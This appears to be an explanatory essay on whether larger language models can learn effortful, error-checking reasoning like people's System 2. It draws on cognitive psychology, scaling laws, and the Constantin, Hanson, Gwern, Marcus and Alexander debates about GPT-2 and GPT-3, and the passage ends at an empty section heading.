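# Whether scaling language models can reproduce effortful, error-checking thought

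## What separates effortful thought from automatic thought, and scale from architecture

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. These programs now write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Researchers disagree about whether they can also work through a problem in steps and correct their own mistakes without being told about them, as people do when they concentrate. Some expect this ability to arrive as the models get larger. Others think it requires a different kind of training, extra software around the model, or a different kind of network.

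The argument goes back to 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, compared the model's prose to what people produce on autopilot. She called the missing ability "effortful attention". The term draws on psychology's old distinction between effortful and automatic thought, which has problems of its own.

### Automatic and effortful thinking

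Psychologists commonly divide thinking into two kinds. Automatic thinking is fast and takes no effort. For example, a student recognises the maths teacher walking into the room whether or not the student is clever, alert or trying. Effortful thinking is slow, and a person has to decide to do it. Nobody sees the square root of 19,163 at a glance, but anyone who knows a method and is willing to use it can work out that it is about 138.43. Frederick (2005) used these two examples in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to introduce a three-question quiz, the Cognitive Reflection Test. Following earlier psychologists, he called the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2.

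In the first question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is 5 cents.

The arithmetic in the bat-and-ball question is easy, but a person has to doubt an answer that already feels finished. Frederick observed that catching the error is nearly the same as solving the problem, since almost everyone who avoids "10 cents" answers "5 cents". He found "10 cents" crossed out in the margins next to "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who gave the wrong answer guessed that 92% of others would get the question right, while people who got it right guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. Of the 3,428 people who took the full test, mostly undergraduates,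 17% got all three questions right and 33% got none. Most wrong answers to the bat-and-ball question are the same. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 68.1% of participants said 10 cents, 28.3% said 5, and only 2.3% gave any other figure. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that passing the test also takes some skill with numbers, so it doesn't measure self-checking alone.

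Psychologists dispute the two-system picture. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed experiments in which people answer the same question twice, first as fast as they can (often while also holding something in memory) and then without a time limit. Most people who end with the correct answer, "5 cents", also give it the first time, whereas the standard account predicts that they would start with "10 cents" and correct it. De Neys also cites a large study in which cutting off deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such problems from 62% to 52%, a smaller drop than we would expect if careful reasoning were the only route to the right answer. He concedes that nobody can prove the quick answers were free of deliberation, since the theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberate.

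In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) reject the division of thought into two types as unsupported and incoherent. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* defends a narrower version, in which fast processes supply a default answer that stands unless higher-order reasoning intervenes.

One of De Neys's objections bears directly on machines. Some process less effortful than System 2 must signal when a person needs to think hard. In the traditional account, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the two conflict. But to detect that "10 cents" conflicts with the careful answer, System 2 would need to have the careful answer, and so would already have to be working.

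### How people notice their own mistakes

The brain seems to have a way of detecting errors that takes little effort. When someone makes a mistake in a fast-paced task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a sharp negative wave called the error-related negativity. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, put its peak at about 50 milliseconds after the error, well before anyone could tell the person about the mistake.

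The flanker task is a common way to produce the wave. A person watches a row of arrows and presses a left or right key to match the middle one, while the arrows on either side often point the other way. Errors in such tasks tend to be quick because the person responds before taking in enough of the picture. People often know at once that they made a mistake, and their next response is slower than usual. *Electrophysiological Correlates of Error Monitoring and Feedback Processing in Second Language Learning* describes both this post-error slowing and the wave.

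Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed the conflict-monitoring account to explain both. When the middle arrow points left and the rest point right, the outer arrows can lead the person to press the right-hand key. The brain is still processing the picture, however, and a moment later the left-hand response becomes active as well, so both responses are briefly active at once. On this account, the wave is the brain's reaction to that overlap. It comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, which then signals other regions to exert more control, and the person slows down. *Narcissism and the perception of failure*, which summarises the theory, adds that a weaker wave of the same shape follows correct responses. That arguably fits an explanation based on degrees of conflict better than one in which only errors trigger the wave.

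*A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* lists rival explanations for the wave, including that it marks a mismatch between the action a person intended and the one they carried out. *Six- to eight-year-olds' performance in the Heart and Flower task* gives four possible causes for the slowing alone, including extra control and a reflexive turn of attention towards the mistake. LoTemplio and colleagues say that little is known about whether the wave changes what people do next. Pressing the wrong key is also a very different error from failing to notice that a paragraph contradicts itself.

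Still, the conflict account offers a possible solution to De Neys's puzzle. Two candidate answers only have to be active together, and some mechanism has to register that they differ, without the brain having the right answer in advance. De Neys reports evidence consistent with this. People who give the tempting wrong answer to problems like the bat-and-ball problem usually take longer and feel less sure than they do on matched problems without a trap.

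### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers then pass through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all known large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text, partly through attention, which draws in information from earlier positions. The original 2017 design had two such stacks, and the GPT models kept only part of it, as Fleuret explains in *Attention Models, World Models, and Going Beyond World Understanding*.

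After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text to produce the next token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

The basic training method is next-token prediction. The network processes a huge body of human writing and receives a penalty at each token of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training changes the network's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the average penalty. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so where the training text contains a wrong sum, giving the wrong digits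 a higher probability lowers the penalty.

The number of layers is fixed, so every token gets the same depth of computation whether it completes a cliché or a proof, and theorists have worked out limits on what a single pass can compute. The generation loop also never removes a token, so a wrong figure stays in the input for everything that follows, and the model can only write a correction after it.

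### Four places an error check could come from

Suppose someone asks a model for 478 + 356. The model forgets to carry the 1 into the tens column and is about to answer 824 instead of 834. Subtraction would reveal the error, since 824 − 356 is 468, not 478. There are four quite different ways a model could come to catch this mistake before answering.

Scale means more parameters, more data or more computing power for training, with the same design and training objective. A larger network might get the carry right, which would be welcome, but it would then be avoiding the error rather than catching it. For scale to supply the check, the larger model would have to detect the slip inside its layers before it outputs any digit, or write 824 in its working and then correct it. The second is plausible because many people have written that they forgot to carry the one, and a good enough predictor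 of human writing should predict such remarks too.

Reinforcement learning, a different training method, keeps the network's design but changes what training rewards. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the final answers, and training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Attempts that end with a subtraction succeed more often, so the model learns to subtract more often. The trained model writes 824, subtracts, gets 468, and starts again. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought, and they call a model that produces long chains of thought after this kind of training a reasoning model.

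A scaffold is ordinary software wrapped around a model. It might send the two numbers to a calculator and return the draft to the model if the results differ, or put the same question to the model nine times and keep the most common answer. Neither method makes the model itself better at arithmetic. The calculator provides an error signal from outside the model, while the vote relies on disagreement among the model's own attempts, which is at least related to the conflict in the flanker task.

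An architectural change alters the computation inside the network. Designers can make the network run the same layers several times before it produces a token, or they can attach a separate module that scores candidate answers. With repeated passes, the network might reach 824 on the first pass and replace it with 834 on a later one, so that the user sees only 834. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a network with extra "thought" positions after each ordinary token. Each extra position takes the hidden state, the list of numbers that the layers have just computed, and puts it through the layers again without choosing a word. The network predicts a real token only after the last extra position. Because the layers are reused, this changes the architecture while adding almost no parameters. The extra passes could let the network check its work, but it still has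 to learn to do so in training.

These sources of improvement can combine, because developers can scale up reinforcement learning just as they scale up next-token prediction. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were less than a year old, describes a tenfold increase in reasoning training between o1 and o3. Someone who says that "scaling" taught models to reason may therefore mean either a bigger version of the old training or a large amount of a new kind.

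### Whether written reasoning is a new architecture

"Architecture" is even harder to define, because a model that reads its own written steps is already, in a sense, a different machine from one that answers in a single pass.

*Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) distinguishes recurrent systems from standard language models by what each carries from one step to the next. A recurrent system computes its next state from its previous state, h(t) = g(h(t−1)), and can continue for as many steps as a problem needs. A standard language model works from the tokens written so far, h(t) = g(o(t−1), o(t−2), …), and a token holds only part of the state that produced it. The paper illustrates the difference with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that passes 610 and 987 to its next step can produce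 1,597 and continue forever, but one that passes only the answer to "is this number above 1,000?" has to start again from the beginning each time.

(A transformer's layers can also draw on numbers computed at earlier positions, but that information moves only up the stack. A finished result gets back to the bottom layer only as a written token.)

Chain of thought makes up for much of the loss, because written steps, such as "carry 1", can record exactly the state that later steps need. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these steps approximate the recurrence that transformers lack. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the substitute would be complete if a model had unlimited tokens and they recorded the state precisely, though real models meet neither condition.

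Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot's one-shot answer to System 1 and its chain of thought to System 2, but under the heading "Single System". The heading fits because the same layers produce both, which also complicates the comparison with human psychology.

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what to call them. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to novelty. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the improvement "proves that architecture is everything". But OpenAI's Nat McAleese described the o models as still "just" language models with reinforcement learning added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

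Chollet used "architecture" to include a search through possible chains of thought, perhaps with a second model to evaluate them, though he said he was speculating about how o3 worked. When the testers raised the number of samples per task from 6 to 1,024, using about 172 times as much computing, the score rose to 87.5% without a change to any layer of the network. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. Training and repeated sampling both contributed to the score in unknown proportions, so the results don't settle how much the architecture contributed.

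On the definitions above, chain of thought is a different way of using the network, which training can then reinforce. It is not an architectural change, because the computation inside each forward pass stays the same. It is also defensible to count the network and its written notes as one machine and say that the architecture did change, but the choice of definition affects what sceptics are claiming. In a statement that circulated as *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet said that language models cannot adapt to novelty, at least until someone puts them in a search loop or something similar. If o3 worked the way he guessed, the exception covers o3, and his claim applies only to models that answer without such a search.

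## 2017 to 2019: the argument that much human speech is babbling

The sceptical case about language models began with *Better Babblers* (2017), in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that most ordinary talk takes less understanding than it seems to, so machines would learn to imitate it before they understood much. In 2019 Constantin applied Hanson's argument to GPT-2.

### Correlations of low and high order

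Hanson describes knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. A writer has to know which word makes a good opening, which word best follows it, which best follows those two, and so on. He calls these levels correlation orders. The same idea applies at larger scales, since a book's first chapter makes some kinds of second chapter more likely than others.

A program might have to predict the next word in this passage: "Maria put the eggs in the cupboard and the milk in the fridge. An hour later she opened the cupboard and took out the ..." From the last word alone, it can predict that a noun is probably coming. From "took out the", it might predict "rubbish", and if it also uses "cupboard", it might predict "plates". The best answer is "eggs", but to predict that, the program has to connect the two sentences and keep track of where Maria put things.

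A program can predict short stretches of text by counting which words follow which. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, and a big enough library contains all the common ones. But there are about 10^94 possible strings of twenty words, so almost every long passage is new, and there is no record of what usually follows it. To predict well over that distance, a program needs a more compact way to represent what is going on, such as a rule that things stay where people leave them. Hanson calls this "deep" knowledge. He thought the machine learning of 2017 captured correlations of middling order, which was enough for games with fixed rules and some kinds of translation but far from enough for many other things people do.

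Hanson thought many people learn little more than which words belong together and which combinations sound good. He concluded this about the median student after eighteen years of grading essays. He found that most students answer an exam question wrongly when the concepts lead to a different answer from the one the word associations suggest. For example (the case is not Hanson's), a student who associates rent control with "affordable" may predict that flats will become easier to find, while the standard supply-and-demand model predicts a shortage.

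Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling". His examples include polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and public intellectuals discussing subjects they don't understand. He says babbling has meaning and can be comforting or exciting, but ignorant audiences often think it reflects a deeper understanding than it does.

Hanson also predicted that once machines babbled well, schools would have to work harder to stop weak students from handing in machine-written essays, and everyone else would try not to sound like a machine. They might do this by making deeper sense, which he would have liked, but they might equally adopt a very distinctive personal style or the ironic, insider talk common on Twitter, where fashions change too quickly and in groups too small for a machine to learn them.

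### Constantin's distinctions between kinds of thought

Constantin came to the subject through the psychology of attention. In an October 2017 essay that *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* links to, she tried to work out which functions of the mind machine learning did not yet address.

Her main distinction was between effortful and effortless thought. Fluent speakers notice a grammatical error without trying, while beginners have to listen for it. Effort is different from focus, since a pianist playing a familiar piece can be completely absorbed without straining. She also separated explicit knowledge from implicit knowledge. Physicists can write the law of gravitation in one line, with variables that stand for things like mass and distance, but people can't write down the rules they use to drive a car. Finally, she separated awareness from lack of awareness.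 Some blind people can guess a light's location much better than chance, while sincerely reporting that they see nothing.

Constantin guessed that neural networks were doing the effortless kind of thinking, because they were best at what people do without effort, such as recognising patterns and controlling movement. She also thought that, in people, effortful attention requires awareness and systematic reasoning usually requires effortful attention. She saw no awareness in the systems of 2017, so she didn't expect them to reason well. This is the weakest step in the essay, because it assumes that reasoning depends on awareness in machines as it does in people, and she said she didn't know whether that held in principle. She explicitly left open the possibility that machines would one day think as people do, and claimed only that they weren't doing so yet.

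A reader pointed her to a network that assembled small programs to answer questions about pictures, such as what shape the red object was. She was impressed until she saw that the researchers had trained it on examples of the correct programs as well as the correct answers. She said it had learned to recognise patterns in examples of reasoning, whereas people can't copy the procedures in someone else's head. By that standard, a machine that learned from written-out reasoning wouldn't clearly count as having learned to reason.

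Her grammar example also slightly weakens her argument, because the fluent speaker catches the error without trying. A system limited to effortless pattern recognition might catch some of its own errors the same way.

### The evidence from hard-to-read fonts

To show that "thinking hard" is a real and separate thing, Constantin cited experiments in which a small obstacle, such as an ugly font, made people reason more carefully. In the best-known one, from 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of whom read it in a font that was hard to read. Those students averaged 2.45 correct answers out of three, against 1.90 for the rest. Alter and colleagues thought the students had worked harder because they mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems.

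Later experiments didn't reproduce the result. *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The original effect came entirely from a question about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students got right in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half got it right, so the 20 students with the normal font had probably done unusually badly. The difficult font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53.

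Meyer and colleagues published two years before Constantin's essay, but people have kept citing the original finding despite plenty of evidence against it. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, counted 1,442 citations of the 2007 paper and only 349 and 139 for the two main replication papers. He also reports that a large replication project found no benefit for syllogisms, another of the improvements Constantin mentioned. On learning, *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, that found no effect of hard-to-read text on recall. The experiment in *Demotivated, but still attentive* found that such text changed neither mind-wandering nor comprehension.

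Constantin's distinction doesn't depend on fonts, though. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) also found that the font made no difference, but that telling people to pay attention and reflect substantially raised their scores on trick questions that involved no maths. So people can apparently do better by deciding to think harder, as her distinction requires, even though a difficult font doesn't make them decide to.

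### Reading GPT-2 with and without attention

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI chose the published samples by hand, so the mistakes Constantin found were in some of the model's better work. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable.

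The most famous sample is a news report about a herd of unicorns. The scientist names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, though Ovid was a Roman poet whose name has nothing to do with horns. In the next sentence the animals have four horns. Later the report suggests that they came from the union of a human and a unicorn, which would require unicorns to exist already. Seattle Review of Books' *ai is too good at writing* (2019) quotes a passage a few lines further on, where they may be descendants of "a lost alien race".

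Other samples go wrong in similar ways. In a continuation of *The Lord of the Rings*, the heroes march out as the morning mist clears, and day turns to dusk in the same sentence. In a story about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists reconstruct his brain using a sample from his upper chest, and the stated volume of a human brain is one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of the real figure.

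The dusk example fits Hanson's account well. Morning mist often clears and day often turns to dusk, so both phrases are likely. A reader finds the contradiction only by considering them together and asking what time it is.

Still, GPT-2 was more than a babbler in the narrowest sense. It could stay on a topic for a page, and it could use distant context much of the time, though not reliably. LAMBADA tests this with passages whose last word people can guess if they read the whole passage but not if they read only the final sentence. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with a previous record of 59% and more than 95% for people.

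Constantin wrote that if she had skimmed the samples, she wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. A few acquaintances found no mistakes even when she asked them to look. She read a sample about Spanish history with interest and found it absurd, but she paid little attention to one about video games, and it seemed fine to her. She advised readers to treat a passage they can't follow as if they had never read it, rather than assume it must be true.

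### Three claims, and what they imply about scale

Constantin's post contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that writing fluently takes little reasoning, and her evidence is GPT-2. The second is that people who aren't concentrating will accept such writing. The third is that reasoning is a distinct ability that casual conversation doesn't reveal. For this she drew on her experience interviewing job applicants, who all seemed bright, though most couldn't solve a simple maths problem.

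Larger models might still learn to reason even if all three claims are true. That a system can be fluent without reasoning doesn't show that practice at predicting text will never teach it to reason. In the passage about Maria, a model that has already learned all the common phrases can reduce its errors further only by keeping track of the eggs. Readers who skim won't see the difference between a model that babbles and one that thinks, which makes progress harder to judge but no less likely. And if reasoning and fluency are separate abilities, one network might still learn both, as one brain does.

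If deep knowledge shows up as correlations of very high order, in Hanson's terms, then the difference between babbling and understanding could be one of degree, and a larger model with more data might close the gap. To conclude that scaling must fail, a sceptic needs a further premise, perhaps that text doesn't contain enough information to learn from, or that the network can't do enough computation before each word. Constantin offered neither premise, but wrote that effortful attention was "generally beyond ML's current capabilities". One reader asked her whether she thought it was only a matter of scale. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to improve performance on tasks like question answering, and Scott Alexander replied to the sceptics that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence.

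### Objections from her readers

Several readers thought Constantin was too hard on people. On her blog she had compared GPT-2's output to the average post on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. One commenter asked for examples, because GPT-2 seemed incoherent in a way that human writing rarely is, even online. This is a good objection, because a dull or ignorant blogger may repeat clichés for a thousand words but usually keeps basic details consistent, such as how many horns an animal has. Another commenter made a related point, that most people do have a unified picture of the world, even if they can't express it formally.

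Other commenters were astonished that Constantin couldn't judge intelligence from conversation. One, who had often changed schools as a child, remembered sizing up new classmates within a day or so. Years later, when a school sorted students with what amounted to an IQ test, the results mostly matched those first impressions, though the commenter admitted that memory is selective. Constantin conceded that she had probably overestimated how common her experience was, and suggested that other people might ask more probing questions than she did. This reduces her third claim to a more modest one, that conversation can hide weak reasoning as long as nobody asks probing questions.

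She didn't concede the point about arithmetic. She said that public school teachers generally couldn't add fractions, and that most job applicants with advanced degrees in biology couldn't solve a simple probability word problem. These are anecdotes, but they don't depend on her impressions of how bright people seemed.

Another reader objected that the title compares two different kinds of thing. Concentration is a passing state, while general intelligence is a capacity that someone still has when daydreaming. The objection seems right, and it limits the comparison with GPT-2, because a person who skims can stop and reread the paragraph, while GPT-2 had no more careful mode to switch to.

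### How carefully people read

Psychologists have good evidence that people miss obvious errors. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know perfectly well that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described the effect in 1981. Moses and Noah are both bearded patriarchs from the same part of the Bible, and the association is apparently close enough for the question to get through. (Some researchers reported that a hard-to-read font helps people notice the trick, but Meyer and colleagues couldn't reproduce that either.)

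Research on "good enough" comprehension found something similar in grammar. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people say that Anna dressed the baby, although the grammar implies that she dressed herself while the baby played. Readers seem to settle for a plausible picture without checking it against every word. One of Constantin's commenters offered a version of this idea as an alternative to hers, suggesting that skimmers may repair contradictory text automatically, much as they overlook a repeated "the". On that view, a skimmer who accepts the unicorn story is using a model of the world that GPT-2 lacked.

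Tests of whether people can spot machine-written text support her in part. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) asked people to judge short news articles. They identified the output of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time, but that of the largest version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark and colleagues, 2021) found accuracy of about 58% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3 across stories, news and recipes. These readers knew that some of the texts came from a machine and were trying to find them, so inattention alone can't explain their failure. Many of them judged by grammar and style more than by whether the content made sense.

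Practice matters a great deal, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to people who often use chatbots for writing, and the majority verdict of the five best was wrong about only one. These experts relied heavily on telltale vocabulary and phrasing, along with qualities such as formality and originality. Much of their detection looks more like a fluent speaker noticing a grammatical error than like the focused, logical thought that Constantin imagined might become the only way to detect a bot.

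### Babble, prune and the missing check

If fluent speech comes from association, something else has to throw out the associations that make no sense. In *Babble* (2018), the blogger alkjash proposed a simple version of this, in which people think by generating many possibilities with a weak, local filter (babble) and then testing them with a strong, global one (prune). A Scrabble player with an open M on the board might run through MAJR, MRAN and MARX before finding MARK. In writing, the weak filter lets through words that are the right part of speech and fit the context, and the strong filter rejects sentences the writer doesn't believe.

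People can train the two stages separately, and alkjash thinks many have them out of balance. Someone who reads a lot but seldom writes may develop a filter so strict that it rejects everything they think of. But in a reply to a reader, alkjash agreed that the babble stage eventually absorbs useful filters, so that a practised writer stops producing the bad candidates at all. If networks learn in the same way, they might need a separate checker only during training, and the finished generator could make fewer mistakes without one.

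One of Constantin's readers suggested building the missing filter by generating 100,000 texts with GPT-2, paying people to mark the errors in reasoning, and training a second network to find them. A sceptical reader replied that a network able to find flaws in reasoning would be much more complex than a language model. But alkjash supposed that people are much better at recognising wisdom than at producing it. If the same is true of machines, the second network could be easier to build than the language model.

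In 2020 another blogger, who had been watching their own thoughts closely, asked whether they were anything more than GPT-2. Most of their thinking seemed to be finding the next good-enough thought by association. But the blogger thought GPT-2 lacked a "check for badness". After a toddler has been burned by a hot stove a few times, the idea of touching it brings the pain to mind before the hand moves. As far as the blogger knew, nothing punished GPT-2 for sloppy thinking after it predicted a word.

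One reply compared this with a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water did little, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He couldn't explain his decision at the time, but the fire hadn't behaved as he expected, and that alarmed him. After training, GPT-2 never compared its predictions with what came next, so it had no equivalent of his surprise.

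The two disagreed about whether scaling could fix this. The blogger wouldn't have been very surprised if a larger GPT developed something like System 2, or turned out not to need it. The respondent thought that deliberate reasoning passes results from one fast process to another through working memory, and that a network without the parts to do this wouldn't develop them from more training data. GPT-2 did have a kind of memory, since it could read back what it had already written. It was hard to say in advance whether that would be enough, and the blogger admitted not knowing enough about the network's internals to predict what it could develop.

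## 2019 to 2023: the bet that larger models stop making mistakes

When one of Constantin's readers asked whether effortful attention was only a matter of scale, there was little evidence on the question. In January 2020, OpenAI published careful measurements of how scale affects language models.

### What the scaling laws measure

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters up to the 1.5 billion of GPT-2. They then measured each network's loss, which is the −ln p penalty averaged over text the network hasn't seen. Where data and training time weren't the bottleneck, the loss fell along a simple curve:

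L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only turn tokens and their positions into numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. More data and more computing power lower the loss in the same way, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. None of the curves had begun to level off at the largest sizes tested.

Loss curves have to level off somewhere because some of what people write is unpredictable. However much a network is trained, it can't reliably predict the house number of a newly introduced character. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this minimum loss, L∞, in the scaling law L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C can stand for model size, data or computing power, and only the second term shrinks as C grows.

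The network's shape hardly affected its loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers. For average web text, then, the number of steps a network computes in a row matters much less than its number of parameters. But problems that need many steps are rare on the web, so a network could fail all of them with almost no effect on its average loss.

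### Why the last errors might require reasoning

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was close to the value extrapolated from the earlier curves. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that this result lent credibility to the old idea that simple networks become intelligent when they are large enough and learn from enough varied data.

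His argument traces what a model learns as its loss falls. The loss is measured in bits per character, and an even guess between two options has a loss of one bit. A program that picks at random among 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" and spaces are common lowers the loss to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, the program's sentences start to make sense.

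After that, the improvements become tiny. If a model writes that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, readers notice, but getting all such pronouns right reduces prediction error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering whether a character in the story is alive or dead reduces it by less than 0.0001 bits. People who play the same guessing game get down to about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern thinks the gap between models and people consists of exactly this sort of thing, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or working out what each guest at a dinner party is plotting.

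These are Hanson's orders of correlation again, ranked by how much learning each one reduces the penalty. Low-order correlations appear in every line, so the network learns them first. After that, only deeper correlations can reduce the penalty further, as with Maria's eggs.

Gwern also explains why a network would learn a rule when it could memorise examples instead. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of them in the space that the general procedure for addition takes up, so early in training it does better by memorising. But memorised sums take up more space as new ones keep arriving, while the procedure stays the same size, so adding eventually becomes the most compact way to predict sums.

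Gwern had never found this argument wholly convincing. It shows that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but not that anyone could train one, which felt to him like a magic trick. Training might take more text than exists. The network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might need a different architecture. GPT-3 convinced him, and in a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that the curves still hadn't bent.

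Gwern seems to have overstated the improvement when he said GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number appears to be in bits and the second in the natural-logarithm units that Kaplan and colleagues used. In those units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop is closer to a quarter. A more serious problem is that nobody had a law connecting loss to skills. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear when they did, and said he knew of no one who had.

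### The prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this idea had already had a fair test in GPT-2 and had failed. In January 2020 he published a list of easy passages that GPT-2 had completed badly. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried nine of them on a newer version of GPT-3.

GPT-2 gave five as the total when someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, while the newer model gave three. GPT-2 predicted that someone who drank a bottle of hydrochloric acid would "get sick of it fast", and the newer model predicted that they would probably die. The newer model still failed a question about keys left in a pub, placing them in the speaker's purse. It correctly gave German as the language of someone who grew up in Hamburg, but then added that the speaker wasn't a native. Alexander scored it between five and seven out of nine, depending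 on how strictly the answers are graded.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had meanwhile published a second list of failures, this time from the original GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Alexander retested six of these examples on the newer model and scored it 4.5 out of six. It now suggested taking the legs off the table. He gave half a mark to an answer that still sent a lawyer with stained trousers to court in his bathing suit but added an excuse for the judge.

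He concluded that whenever Marcus presents a failure as evidence of missing intelligence, a later model fixes it within a year or two. He didn't claim that this proves Marcus wrong. GPT models might still lack something essential, but none of these examples showed what it was.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the models had improved, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but said that newer models would still fail at the same kinds of task, such as physical reasoning and keeping track of objects. Only the failures on particular examples had gone away, he said. His published prompts might by then have been in the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Alexander had anticipated this and checked each prompt against a similar one of his own.

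Davis had a stronger objection, that Alexander had retested only the failures and so couldn't have noticed if the newer model had got worse at anything. These models also choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would get some of its failed prompts right on a second try. When Davis ran the whole second list, he found a more modest improvement, with some answers worse than before. But Marcus and Davis's prompts were biased too, because they wrote them to be difficult and threw out the ones that a game built on GPT-3 had answered sensibly. So neither side's tally measures how often these models made mistakes in general.

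The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of scale. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers, and some of the improvement may have come from that training.

In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. A five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so he took her score as a sign that weak reasoning can be an early stage of good reasoning. He also cited Constantin's point that adults who aren't concentrating make GPT-like mistakes. But he thought that logic itself develops from many layers of pattern-matching, and that a bigger network might develop it too. The child is weak evidence for that, because children change in many ways besides size between five and adulthood.

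Their forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Alexander gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without a further paradigm shift, so he too thought one was probably needed. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put the chance that one was needed at 90%. He would count it as a shift if language models became one component of a larger system, with a memory for facts that the system could read and write. Neither said clearly whether a new way to train the same network would count. Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

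### The bet on image models

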